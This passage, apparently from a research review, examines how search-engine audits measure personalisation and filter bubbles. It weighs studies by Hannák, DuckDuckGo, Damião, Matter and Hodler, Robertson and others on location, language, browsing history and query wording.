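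The main weakness of sock puppets is their short histories. Each browser in the third group had visited 20 news pages, while a real Google user may have years of searches. If a search engine needs a long record before it personalises results, sock puppets will miss the effect. The researchers also choose the queries, which are often bland. Urman and colleagues searched for politicians' names without any description to get the least biased results. Damião and colleagues used more contentious queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict, along with neutral ones such as "how to tie a tie".

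Search engines also try to detect and block automated users. In *Auditing Source Diversity Bias in Video Search Results Using Virtual Agents* (2021), an average of 33 of the 34 browsers completed each search on Google, but only 17 did on Yandex, a Russian search engine. For some queries, Yandex returned results to only 10. Blocking reduces the number of comparisons, and it could distort the results if the remaining browsers are not typical. Researchers therefore work hard to make their accounts look human. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) routed accounts through residential internet addresses in the United States, set the time zone and language to match, and tested the set-up against several bot detectors.

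AI can make simulated users behave less mechanically. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X after the 2024 US election. They used a language model to choose whether each account would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, based on one of 14 invented personas. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, but some gave X a different age, gender or location. This let the researchers separate X's response to a user's stated age, for example, from its response to the way older people behave. However, an AI system playing a conservative pensioner may not behave as a real pensioner would.

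Data donation instead uses real people's accounts and histories. In the fixed-query version, volunteers install software that runs the same searches at the same times in all their browsers. Urman and colleagues describe a study by Puschmann, who used a plug-in to query Google at regular intervals before the 2017 German federal election. But volunteers differ in many ways at once, including location, device and interests, so it is hard to tell which of these caused a difference in results. They may also be unlike other users, since they must be willing to let researchers track them and able to install the software. Without control accounts running the same searches at the same time, this design has no noise baseline.

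Other browser extensions record the searches that people make anyway, and can also record which links they open. A study in *Nature*, summarised in Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*, compared the results that Google showed to Democrats and Republicans with the news they engaged with. Researchers can't make this comparison with sock puppets, because they decide what the sock puppets click on. But people who search naturally rarely type the same words at the same moment, and Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021) point out in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* that it is hard to control systematically for time and location in such data. Natural searches are therefore good evidence of what people see, but not of whether personalisation caused it.

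### DuckDuckGo's test of Google

The DuckDuckGo study that Google responded to in December 2018 shows how research can go wrong without a noise baseline. DuckDuckGo competes with Google and promotes itself as the search engine that doesn't track its users, so it had an interest in finding a filter bubble. But it published its data and code, so others can check the analysis.

According to DuckDuckGo's *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"*, 87 volunteers in the United States searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at 9 p.m. Eastern Time on 24 June 2018. They searched first in private browsing mode while signed out of Google, then in normal mode. The main analysis covered the 76 who used desktop computers. In private mode, 57% of them got a results page for "immigration" that nobody else got, compared with 68% for "gun control" and 92% for "vaccinations".

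DuckDuckGo tried to rule out explanations other than personalisation. Everyone searched at about the same time, and the analysts replaced links to local sites with a placeholder, so links to two different towns' newspapers counted as the same. The company also argued that A/B tests would have changed the page slightly for only a few people. It assumed that, without a filter bubble, nearly everyone would have seen the same page.

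DuckDuckGo did not run identical browsers side by side to test that assumption. The later experiments in Frankfurt suggest that it was wrong, since identical browsers got different results even on DuckDuckGo, which by the company's own standard would mean that its search engine had a filter bubble too.

Counting unique pages also exaggerates small differences, because one swapped link is enough to make a page unique. Suppose Google used no information about its users and tossed a coin to decide each of ten small details of a page, such as which of two similar links came first. There would be 1,024 equally likely pages, and about 93% of 76 people would get one that nobody else had. With seven coin tosses, about 56% would. These percentages are close to the highest and lowest that DuckDuckGo found. Chance could therefore have produced DuckDuckGo's results, although the calculation doesn't show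 that it did.

DuckDuckGo's stronger evidence came from comparing each person's results in private and normal mode. For "gun control", a person's two pages had an average edit distance of 1.03, compared with 2.89 for the private pages of two randomly chosen people. The other two queries showed the same pattern. Each volunteer's results were therefore fairly stable across the two modes. DuckDuckGo concluded that Google was tailoring results even in private mode, and noted that websites can identify people by their IP address and browser settings.

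But the volunteer's location, connection and computer were also the same in both modes. Google could have sent both searches to the same data centre, or used the location to reorder national sites, which the placeholders would not have corrected. Private mode should hide at least some of a person's history, yet pages varied about as much as in normal mode. That could mean that Google recognised people anyway, or that their histories made little difference. Researchers can't tell which from DuckDuckGo's data.

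Google made the same basic criticism in its reply. In a statement quoted in Southern's *Google Refutes DuckDuckGo's Claims of Creating a "Filter Bubble"*, the company said that the study wrongly treated every difference as personalisation and did not appear to have controlled effectively for time and location. The second point was only partly fair, because DuckDuckGo had tried to control for both, although volunteers who run six searches by hand won't stay synchronised to the second. Google added in an email that personalisation was most common when a search was vague, according to Axios' *Google search results vary widely by user, new study says*. Google had as much at stake in the answer as DuckDuckGo, and its reply included no measurement of the baseline either.

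DuckDuckGo could have fixed the main problem by running the same search in two fresh, identical browsers on each volunteer's connection, at the same moment as the volunteer's own search. The difference between the two fresh browsers' results would have been the baseline for ordinary variation. If the volunteer's results had differed from theirs by clearly more than that, with the same location and type of device, that would have been good evidence that Google was using the person's history.

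### What counts as evidence of personalisation

A difference in results counts as personalisation only if it is larger than the difference between identical users searching at the same moment, and if it varies with something in the user's own record while location, language and device stay the same. It should also recur on other days and with new accounts, because an auditor who tests many attributes will find some differences by chance. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, testing 20 attributes that have no effect produces one false positive on average.

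Showing that personalisation is absent is harder. Hannák and colleagues acknowledged that their method could detect personalisation but not rule it out, since they could test only some attributes and queries. An audit that finds nothing above the baseline can show at most that any effect was too small to detect for those queries, with histories of that length, at that time.

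## Do search engines give different people different results for the same query?

They do, and location accounts for most of the differences that auditors have been able to explain. Language also matters. Audits disagree about whether past searches and browsing have a lasting effect. The effects researchers have found were modest and did not reliably favour the user's own politics.

### How different are the pages?

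In experiments in 2012 and 2013, Hannák and colleagues compared the search results of 200 Google users with those of new accounts. After subtracting the noise baseline, they found an average difference of 11.7 percentage points. For 100 Bing users, the difference was 15.8 points. Roughly one result in nine on Google and one in six on Bing therefore differed for some reason other than chance.

When the researchers examined the most affected results, they found that location, rather than people's own records, accounted for most of the differences on Google. The names of the retail chains Gap, Hollister and Home Depot were among the ten most affected queries. Differences due to location count as customisation, so personalisation must account for less than 11.7 points, perhaps much less.

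A technical problem also affected the Google figure. Google refused encrypted searches sent through the researchers' server, so the volunteers' searches were unencrypted while the control accounts' searches were encrypted. In a pilot test, two encrypted browsers got almost exactly the same links (a Jaccard index of 0.998), but an encrypted and an unencrypted browser got less similar links (0.95). This difference in encryption would have made the figure too high. However, Google stated on its unencrypted pages that it had turned off some types of personalisation, which would have made the figure too low.

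In tests that varied login and location, the first result changed least often, in 5% of cases on Google and 3% on Bing. The seventh result changed most often on Google (33%), and the eighth on Bing (26%). These figures include ordinary variation, which was less than half as large at nearly every position. When Google's first result changed, the new one had usually come from second place, and in 18% of cases the old one disappeared from the page.

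Later studies of real users have covered far more pages. For the Australian Search Experience, nearly 1,000 people installed a browser plug-in that regularly ran a fixed set of searches on Google Search, Google News, Google Video and YouTube. *Assessing Recommendation Diversity in Search Results* (Bruns, Angus and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants donated 4.85 million results pages, containing nearly 42 million results, over ten months in 2021 and 2022. The queries included the names of politicians and parties, and topical words such as "COVID", "vaccine" and "lockdown".

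The team scored each pair of results pages from 0, for entirely different results, to 1, for the same results in the same order. For "Scott Morrison", the name of Australia's prime minister at the time, the average score in October 2021 was 0.91. Two drops in the score had nothing to do with individual users. The first came on 15 October, when reports of a major press conference appeared among the usual background pages about him. The second lasted several days from 23 October, while Google showed fewer web links to make room for other boxes.

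The volunteers had different locations, devices and histories, and the project didn't use identical browsers to measure ordinary variation. This matters less than it did for DuckDuckGo's study because the pages were so similar. The gap between 0.91 and 1 reflects all causes of difference, including chance, so personalisation can't have had more than a small effect on these results.

Bruns and colleagues go further, writing that the idea of individual filter bubbles in search "has by now been thoroughly disproven". Their data support this for short, general queries like a politician's name. They could not test more contentious queries, because the plug-in's searches appeared in the volunteers' own search histories, and the researchers did not want to leave searches for anti-vaccination material there. In 2024 they began a second phase that avoids this problem by using virtual machines with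 invented personas, and that covers a much wider range of queries. The abstract of their September 2025 conference paper describes this phase's design but gives no results.

*Web Search Personalization during the US 2020 Election* (Matter and Hodler, 2025) used 150 automated browsers in 25 American cities to search for news about the election, and the pages they got were much less similar. In an earlier version of the study, *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022), the average Jaccard index for two browsers making the same search on the same day was 0.58, which is about the score for two pages of eight results with six websites in common. Few pairs of browsers got identical pages.

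These two scores are not evidence that American results are more personalised than Australian ones. They are on different scales, because the Australian score takes account of order and the Jaccard index doesn't. The American browsers also searched for whatever was most in the news, such as "illegal ballots" or "national guard in capitol", from cities with different local newspapers and television stations. The 0.58 combines the effects of location, browsing history and chance.

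Findings from European data donations fall somewhere between these two pictures. In *What did you see?*, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) analysed results from more than 1,500 volunteers in the five weeks before the German federal election of September 2017. Damião and colleagues list this study among those that found no significant personalisation by political profile. For the bachelor's thesis *Inside the “Black Box”*, Vuillermoz (2024) collected Dutch users' results for 21 keywords on five search engines over a week. The results were fairly uniform, particularly on Google, and differed mainly in order.

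In 2026 the University of Twente reported on a larger Dutch study, in which nearly 400 people used a browser extension to collect search results over three months. Results varied a great deal between users, between search engines and over time, but the differences kept shifting. The researchers concluded that search engines produce temporary patterns rather than fixed bubbles, and that these patterns sometimes match differences in age, education or political preference.

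The announcement gives no effect sizes and mentions no identical browsers for measuring ordinary variation. This is a serious gap, because ordinary variation would also produce constantly shifting differences. Early findings from the same project also point to modest effects. In SIDN's *How search engines and search behaviour influence online polarisation*, one of the researchers said that the top results were often uniform and the lower ones varied more. He also said that older, wealthier users often got different results from younger, less wealthy ones. But these groups may well live in different places and use different devices, and the team had not yet analysed the content of the results.

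### Location

Hannák and colleagues tested the effect of location by running otherwise identical accounts through computers in ten US states. Result pages from different states had an average Jaccard index of 0.87 on Bing and 0.91 on Google, where pages differed by about one result. A search for the furniture chain "pier one" from California returned a local news story about a shop opening, while the same search from Massachusetts returned a map and a directory of branches around Boston.

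Location made practically no difference to DuckDuckGo's results in 2012 and 2013, but it did in 2024, when Damião and colleagues ran browsers in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York that differed only in location. DuckDuckGo was the only search engine they tested on which the effect was statistically significant. Its results pages differed more between countries than within the same country, both for general queries such as "how to tie a tie" and for queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict. DuckDuckGo says it adjusts results to people's approximate locations but doesn't use their exact ones.

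On Google and Yahoo, the effect of location alone was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so their general statement that location significantly influences results is too broad for this part of the experiment. But they could easily have missed a small effect, because they used 27 queries of each kind and about ten browsers per country, and few of the queries had an obvious local answer. The null result therefore doesn't show that Google ignores location.

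Many location-based differences are useful and have no political content. In the Australian data, "vaccine" was one of the few queries for which results clearly varied between people, because Google listed nearby vaccination centres. According to Damião and colleagues, a 2015 audit by Chloe Kliman-Silver and others found that location affected local queries more than political ones.

News is an exception, because local news outlets can differ in their politics. For their US election study, Matter and Hodler placed six automated browsers in each city, two with a Democratic browsing history, two with a Republican one and two non-partisan. They scored the results from −100 for the most liberal to 100 for the most conservative, using five existing indices of websites' political leanings. Browsers in Democratic cities got more liberal results than browsers in Republican cities, whatever their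 browsing history. In the 2022 version of the study, the researchers traced this mainly to local news sites.

This pattern differs from the one Pariser described. A conservative in a liberal city and a liberal next door would both get results that lean slightly left, so the conservative would see more opposing views than without the location adjustment. However, most people in a strongly partisan city share the local view. For them, location could have much the same effect as a filter bubble, without Google using any information about them as individuals. The 2022 version compares this with the period before the web, when people bought the newspapers that were popular locally.

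Damião and colleagues looked for a similar effect between countries. They took the news articles that appeared for ten conflict queries, translated them into English and removed anything that identified the publisher. Workers hired online and the AI model GPT-4o then rated each article on a five-point scale from pro-Israel to pro-Palestine. The researchers kept a human rating only if at least two workers agreed on it.

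The workers rated more articles as pro-Israel than as pro-Palestine. The AI model rated many more articles as neutral than the workers did, and more of the rest as pro-Palestine than as pro-Israel. In both sets of ratings, though, pro-Palestine articles made up a smaller share of the top three results on Google and DuckDuckGo than of the page as a whole. According to the workers' ratings, this drop was largest in Israel. On Yahoo, the AI model's ratings were similar in every country.

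The overall balance therefore depends on who did the rating, but the drop near the top of the page is harder to dismiss. It still doesn't show that search engines match results to people's opinions, because the researchers compared countries and didn't measure their residents' views. They could not obtain connections in the Palestinian territories, Lebanon or Iran, so they used Saudi Arabia instead, which they acknowledge was not ideal.

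### Language

In their second round, Damião and colleagues also changed the browser's language setting to Hebrew in Israel, Arabic in Saudi Arabia, Portuguese in Brazil and English in New York. The queries were still mostly in English. On Google, pages from different countries now differed significantly more than pages from the same country, for both general and conflict queries. For conflict queries, the differences between countries were also larger than when only location varied. On Yahoo, the language setting made no significant difference.

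This suggests that language matters a good deal on Google, but the design can't fully separate its effect from that of location, because each language appeared in only one country. If the researchers had also set some browsers in Israel to Arabic and some in Saudi Arabia to Hebrew, they could have measured each effect separately. Instead, they have to infer the effect of language by comparing two rounds run at different times. They repeated the second round three times and found no trend, which makes it less likely that timing explains the difference.

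Some of the differences may be trivial. The Hebrew and Portuguese versions of a Wikipedia article, for example, have different links but could have nearly the same content. To check for this, the researchers replaced each link with a category, such as news or entertainment, and compared the pages again. Some differences remained on Google and DuckDuckGo, so one page might have had a news site where another had an encyclopaedia. The check can't detect whether two news sites had different content.

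Bruns and colleagues also give Australians whose browsers are set to a language other than English as an example of a group whose results differ from everyone else's.

### Signing in

Hannák and colleagues compared signed-in users with users who deleted their cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, after every search. Google gave both groups the same links, but on average two results changed places. The order also differed, but less, for users who kept their cookies without signing in. On Bing, cookies affected both the choice of links and their order.

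The researchers had just created these accounts, which had hardly any history. Signing in itself therefore seems to have changed the results, perhaps because Google ranked results slightly differently for users it could recognise. Such an effect wouldn't put users in separate bubbles, because everyone who signed in would get it.

Studying real users' accounts can show whether signing in matters more when Google has a history of the user's activity. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, recruited 187 people in the United States in the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. A browser extension opened an ordinary window and a private one side by side and ran the same searches in both. It began with 21 queries, such as "Donald Trump", "Republican" and "Putin", and added the four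 completions that Google suggested for each.

Robertson and colleagues compared searches made in a normal and a private window on the same computer, in the same place and at the same time. The private window could not use the person's cookies. They found larger differences between the two windows for people who were signed in to Google. The differences also varied with the query, the date, people's political preferences and how many other Google services they used. DuckDuckGo also compared private and normal mode, but its searches were not simultaneous.

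The study's design measures the combined effect of everything Google knew from the person's cookies and account, so it can't separate the effect of signing in from that of the history that comes with it. It also leaves out the influence of the previous search, which Google says applies in private windows too and so should have affected both pages equally. People who stay signed in may also differ from those who don't in other ways, such as how much they search.

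The German data from 2017 suggest the same thing. An analysis by HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, found that big news sites such as *Der Spiegel* and *Focus* and the candidates' own pages made up a larger share of the results for people who were not signed in. Signed-in users also got a long list of minor sites that nobody else saw. This would be expected if Google was tailoring results to people it knew more about, but a larger or more widely scattered group of users would also collect more minor sites by chance. Many of the volunteers had also joined through the *Spiegel* website, so they probably weren't typical German searchers.

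### Past searches and browsing

The filter-bubble thesis depends mainly on personalisation based on users' past searches, clicks and browsing, which Hannák and colleagues tested in several ways. Some accounts ran 100 extra searches a day matched to a particular age, income, education level or ethnic group. Others also clicked on the matching results, or visited five pages on each of 50 websites a day. After 30 days, none of these accounts' results differed from the control accounts' results by more than the noise.

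For the accounts that kept clicking on a favourite news site, the site's average position was also almost the same as for the control account. Any difference was smaller than one place on the page and did not grow over the month. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that Google might use a user's history only within the few minutes in which one search affects the next.

*It matters how you google it?* (2024) reports a similar null result from a more recent experiment. Automated users with different search histories looked up immigration and climate change on Google, and their histories did not lead to substantially different sources. Bruns and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of Google News by Haim and others, and a 2023 one by Nechushtai and others, as evidence against individual filter bubbles. By contrast, Damião and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Google News searches by Le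 and others as evidence that a user's political leaning can affect the slant of results, especially in top news listings.

In *Web Search Personalization During the US 2020 Election*, Matter and Hodler (2024) gave their automated browsers much longer histories, from 22 October 2020 to 8 February 2021. Each Democratic or Republican browser visited several websites a day from a set of ten popular with that party's supporters. It also ran searches using the party's typical vocabulary and always opened the first result. In the appendix, Matter and Hodler compared this vocabulary with search data for each state to check that it was realistic. The Republican terms were relatively more popular in states where Republicans won more votes, with a correlation of 0.49.

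Once a day, all the browsers searched for the same election terms without being signed in to an account. The more often a browser had visited its favourite sites, the more of those sites appeared on its first page, and they also ranked slightly higher. The increase in the number of favourite sites was greater in the box of top stories. In 2012 and 2013, by contrast, Hannák and colleagues found that the news links inside Google's results pages were the same for everyone.

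Democratic and Republican browsers still got results with about the same political slant. Favouring familiar sites did not make the results one-sided here, because the sites that gained were mostly large and fairly centrist. Strongly partisan sites had so little chance of reaching the first page that a small boost made no difference.

The way the researchers built the histories may partly explain this. They chose each browser's popular sites at random, regardless of its politics, and the sites that marked it as Democratic or Republican were mostly much less popular than CNN, Fox News or the *New York Times*. A real conservative might read Fox News every day and never open CNN. Since Google seems to favour familiar sites that are also prominent, that person could get more one-sided results than the simulated Republicans did. The 2025 version of the study reports strong evidence of a political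 split between places, but limited evidence of one between users in the same place.

### A closer look at the 2024 browsing test

Damião and colleagues concluded that browsing history influences results, contrary to the search engines' claims. They based this partly on the finding that pages differed more in the third round, when browsers had histories, than in the earlier rounds. This comparison is weak because the rounds took place at different times, and none of the differences between the second and third rounds was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

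Their direct test is better. At each location, six browsers with a history and two without one searched at the same time, all with the same language setting. Three of the six had visited news articles about the conflict, and the other three had visited articles on subjects such as sport, films and health. The researchers compared each group's pages with those of the browsers without a history. In the table, 0 means identical pages and 1 means pages with nothing in common. The last column compares browsers without a history with each other, which gives the noise baseline.

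| Search engine and type of query | Conflict history v. none | General history v. none | None v. none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, conflict | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Google, general | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| DuckDuckGo, conflict | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| DuckDuckGo, general | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Yahoo, conflict | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Yahoo, general | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

History had a significant effect only on Google. For conflict queries, having a history roughly doubled the difference between pages. The result for general queries was borderline (p = 0.04) and would not be significant after correcting for the six such tests run. History had no effect on Yahoo, which says openly that it uses people's browsing history. The researchers' claim that DuckDuckGo's results also responded to history has little support, because the differences could easily be due to chance.

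The test separates the effect of browsing history from those of location and language, which were the same for browsers with and without a history. But the effect on Google was almost as large for browsers with a history of pages about sport and films as for those with a history of pages about the conflict. If Google had been tailoring results to an interest in the conflict, the two groups should have differed more. The scores fit better with the idea that Google treats any browser with stored cookies differently from one without.

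This could also explain why 20 page visits had an effect in 2024 when a month of heavy browsing had none in 2012 and 2013. Hannák and colleagues compared accounts with a browsing history to accounts without one, all of them signed in and with cookies, whereas Damião and colleagues compared browsers with cookies from news sites to browsers without them. To find out whether the content of the history matters, Damião and colleagues would need to test whether conflict readers' results differ more from general readers' results than from each other's.

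With the study's setting for rank-biased overlap, swapping the first two results on a page gives a difference of 0.30. The average difference on Google between a browser with a history and one without was smaller than that swap would produce. Two identical browsers on Yahoo differed by more than that. The Google baseline is also uncertain, because each country had at most one pair of browsers without a history.

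Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that it personalises results only for people signed in to an account. None of the browsers in this study or the US election study had signed in, yet in both, Google's results depended on the browser's earlier activity.

### Topic

All of these causes affect some queries more than others. Across the experiments by Hannák and colleagues, 88% of Google's results for questions beginning "what is" were identical, compared with 66% for queries about gadgets. Politics was the most affected category on both Google and Bing. Among real users, the least affected queries included "what is gout" and "what is gluten", while "job creation", "tax cuts" and "abortion" were among the most affected on Bing.

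One likely reason is that, as with "Egypt" or "BP", many pages about abortion may be almost equally relevant, so a small adjustment can reorder them. New political pages also appear constantly, and political results changed more from day to day than most others. The high ranking of politics therefore doesn't show that search engines give special weight to people's political views.

Damião and colleagues reported that results for conflict queries were more tailored than those for general ones, but only one of their 18 comparisons, across three search engines and three rounds, remained significant after correction. That comparison used DuckDuckGo browsers with identical settings, including location and language, so it shows that results for conflict queries vary more by chance, not that they are more tailored.

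The history test on Google offers better support for the claim. After subtraction of the noise baseline, reading about the conflict changed the result pages by 0.12 for conflict queries and 0.06 for general ones, compared with 0.10 and 0.04 for browsers that had read about other subjects. In both groups, history had about twice the effect or more when the query was contentious. These figures come from only ten queries of each kind, which the researchers had picked because their results varied least between countries in the earlier rounds. They argue that other queries would probably have shown larger effects. That may be true for location, but browsing history does not necessarily matter for queries whose results vary a lot between countries.

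## How much of the difference comes from the words people type and the links they choose?

The words people type and the links they choose probably account for most of the difference, at least in the political slant of what they read. Studies that compare people's choices with Google's use of their past behaviour have mostly found that the choices matter more. Nobody has measured the exact share of each, and one study of abortion searches found some evidence for the opposite.

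The audits described so far gave every user the same query, so any difference in results had to come from something else. Outside an experiment, people choose their own words. Someone who doubts a policy and someone who supports it may search for it with different questions, get different results, and then open different links. They would end up reading different information even if the search engine kept no record of either of them. This is called selective exposure, and it can happen both when a person types a query and when they choose a link.

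### Do people with different views type different words?

After the US presidential election of November 2020, some people searched Google for "Trump won" and others for "Biden won". Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, compared these searches with each state's vote. People in states with a higher Republican share tended to search more for "Trump win" or "Trump won" relative to the Biden versions, with a correlation of 0.53. The data compare states, so they can't show which individuals typed what.

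The link between what people believe and what they type is weaker for individuals. Leung and Urminsky asked 768 people what they believed about six subjects, including caffeine, nuclear energy and future crime rates, and what they would type into Google to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each query leaned. Most queries were neutral, and the share that leaned either way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. Queries tended to lean towards what people already believed, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.24, so beliefs accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in how queries leaned.

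The correlation was higher, at 0.34, among another 713 people who each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the query to confirm what they believed, and excluding that 8% barely changed the result. Apparently, people can ask a one-sided question even when they sincerely want an answer.

The link may be stronger for political subjects. Ekström, Madison and colleagues (2023), in *The search query filter bubble*, gave 54 people in Sweden six possible queries on each of eight political topics and asked which they would normally use. The choices on immigration included "immigration open society" and "immigration repatriation". On every topic except Islam, people tended to pick queries that matched their political leaning. That leaning, together with age and sex, explained 12% to 39% of the variation in the slant of the queries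 they chose.

But the participants had to choose from a list of queries that Ekström and colleagues had written to be politically loaded. The researchers had first looked for real queries on Google Trends, but most were neutral, such as "immigration 2021". At least two participants said they might not have used any of the listed queries. The experiment therefore shows which loaded query people prefer, but it probably exaggerates how often they type one.

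### Does different wording bring different results?

In the second half of the Swedish study, the further right a query leaned, the further right its results tended to lean. Ekström and colleagues ran all 48 queries through Google and printed the top six results for each. Fifteen people who had not seen the queries arranged the pages for each topic from left-wing to right-wing. The slant of the pages had a correlation of 0.60 with the slant of the queries, which means that the query explained about 36% of the variation. However, titles often repeat the words of a query, so the raters may partly have been judging the wording of the queries.

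The 2024 experiment *It matters how you google it?* compared the effects of query wording and search history. It built on a 2022 survey of 1,994 Dutch people, *Searching differently?*, in which van Hoof, Meppelink and colleagues argued that the way people frame an issue carries over into their search terms. The experiment used immigration and climate queries of the kind that earlier research had linked to people's politics. Different queries led to substantially different sources, but the automated users' different search histories did not.

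This is the most direct test of the two explanations, because the researchers varied both in one experiment. The comparison is still slightly uneven, because a query has its full effect whoever types it, while an invented history may contain too little information for Google to act on.

There is also good evidence on the other side. Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020), in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, found that Google largely evened out the differences between liberals' and conservatives' queries. They asked people in California, Ohio and Texas for five searches they would use to learn about a Senate candidate. After leaving out moderates and the undecided, they had answers from 1,045 people, which they reduced to 1,878 distinct queries. They ran these the day before the election in a browser with no history.

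Trielli and Diakopoulos measured the overlap between conservatives and liberals by dividing the number of shared items by the size of the smaller set. For the Democratic candidate in California, conservatives supplied 195 distinct queries and liberals 170, with 29 in common, so the overlap was 29/170, or 0.17. For the links those queries returned, it was 365/838, or 0.44. Across all six candidates, the overlap averaged 0.17 for queries and 0.45 for links. Removing every query that both sides had used reduced the overlap in links by only 16%.

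The sources were even more alike. The average correlation between how often each website appeared for liberals and for conservatives was 0.985, although ten sites supplied about half of the results for each candidate, and a few big sites can produce a high correlation by themselves. Websites that appeared for only one side made up at most 7.9% of that side's results and weren't especially partisan. The most common of these for liberals searching about Ohio's Democratic candidate was the film database IMDb, and for conservatives searching about one of the California candidates it was the California Democratic Party's site.

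The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the American queries contained a candidate's name, and the largest group contained little else. Google has an obvious set of pages for a named politician, whatever words surround the name. "Immigration repatriation" and "immigration open society" share only a topic, and hardly any page would be a good result for both. Differences in wording therefore matter less when the part that the queries share is more specific.

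### Abortion searches by students

Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for Affirmation*, studied real people's attitudes, their search queries and the results those queries returned. Their preprint, *Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* (2024), describes the method in detail. In June 2022 they surveyed 227 undergraduates at a large university on the US East Coast and used nine statements about abortion to sort them into pro-life, pro-choice and neutral groups.

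The students then imagined seeing eight social media posts and wrote a query to follow up each one. Two of the posts, about cooking chicken, served as a comparison. For four of the eight, the students ran their queries on their own computers and pasted in the results page. One of these four posts was about washing chicken, and the others were about a doctor who had lost their licence for performing an abortion, a Catholic bishop forced out over his position on abortion, and a false story that Planned Parenthood, a network of reproductive health clinics, was illegally selling fetuses.

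Pro-life and pro-choice students got different sources, titles and summaries. The difference was at least 16% larger than between randomly shuffled groups. The chicken search showed no such difference. The two sides' queries were similar in meaning and style but used different words. In a statistical model, attitudes were linked to results through those words, with no significant direct link.

Habib and colleagues then entered the students' queries into blank profiles on a laboratory computer, which removed any influence of the students' search histories. The students' attitudes still affected the results through the wording of their queries, about as much as before, but the model now explained about 30% of the variation in results, down from 50%.

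The rerun doesn't show that personalisation caused the missing two-fifths, because moving the searches to the laboratory also removed differences in location, device and time of search. It is also puzzling that wording explained a smaller share of the differences that remained. If search histories had simply added differences of their own, removing them should have raised that share. The fall suggests that something about the students' own accounts or circumstances was pulling the results in the same direction as their wording, but the rerun can't show what this was or how large its effect was.

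The political slant of the sources gives a clearer hint. Pro-life students were more likely to get right-leaning sources and pro-choice students left-leaning ones, but this pattern weakened on the blank profiles. For the Planned Parenthood story, pro-life students also got more low-credibility sources, but that difference disappeared on the blank profiles. Habib and colleagues concluded that search history and other personal signals affected the choice of sources more than wording did.

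This finding conflicts with the Dutch experiment, and it is the best evidence in these studies that people's choices don't explain all of the difference. But it comes from one university, where 96% of the participants were aged 18 to 20. It also covers only one issue, abortion, at about the time the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Search results about abortion must have been changing quickly that summer, so even a short delay before the rerun could have changed which sources appeared.

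Habib and colleagues also reported that the titles and summaries matched the students' attitudes, even though the queries had no detectable leaning. They measured leaning by how closely the words were associated with "pro-life" or "pro-choice" in ordinary web text. This method captures vocabulary better than opinion, since an article attacking the pro-life movement would use many of the movement's own terms.

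They suggest that people with similar views use similar words and then click similar links, so Google learns which pages suit each wording. They did not test this, but it is plausible because Navboost counts everyone's clicks on a page for a particular query. If mostly pro-life searchers use a certain phrase, the pages they prefer could rise in the results for anyone who types it, even with a blank profile. The results would then reflect a group's opinions without Google using any individual's record.

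### What people see and what they open

Researchers need to record both the results page and the clicks to learn what people do with search results. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, did this during the 2018 and 2020 US election seasons. They surveyed people about their politics and invited them to install a browser extension that saved the Google results pages they saw. They also collected records of which results people opened and which websites they visited overall.

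*Nature* published the study in 2023. The final version covers 102,114 results pages from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020, according to *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan* (Stening, 2023). The figures below come from the 2022 preprint, which had slightly different totals.

Robertson and colleagues scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats shared its links on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did). They then compared the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

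| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News on their Google results pages | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they opened from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News they visited overall | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In both years, the gap in what people saw was less than a third of the gap in what they visited overall. The 2020 gap in overall visits was as large as the gap between Fox News and the further-right Breitbart. The gap in what people saw was closer to that between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*.

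Part of the small gap in exposure came from what users typed. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news on Google than independents did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the words in people's queries. Even with that adjustment, strong Republicans opened more right-leaning sources than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents in what they opened from Google, although they favoured left-leaning news in their browsing as a whole.

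For the average participant, about 2% of results pages in 2018 and 0.7% in 2020 contained at least one unreliable news site. In 2020, 7% of participants accounted for 90% of the visits to such sites from Google.

Smaller experiments have found the same preference. Ekström and colleagues report that in their earlier eye-tracking study, 48 people with clear political leanings viewed mixed pages of search results, spent longer on links from their own side and clicked them more often. In an experiment described in *Adapting the Selective Exposure Perspective to Algorithmically Governed Platforms*, Slechten, Courtois and colleagues (2022) changed the order of Google results. The order affected what participants read, but they still steered towards information that fitted their prior beliefs. According to Habib and colleagues, participants in that experiment were more likely to search again when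 the results conflicted with their beliefs.

### Objections to the *Nature* study

The participants were volunteers who agreed to let researchers track their browsing, and Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that those who installed the extension in 2020 were not a random subset of the people surveyed. Different companies recruited the two samples, and both samples showed the same pattern, which makes a fluke less likely. But neither sample includes people who refuse to be tracked. The study also covered only desktop computers and the first page of results.

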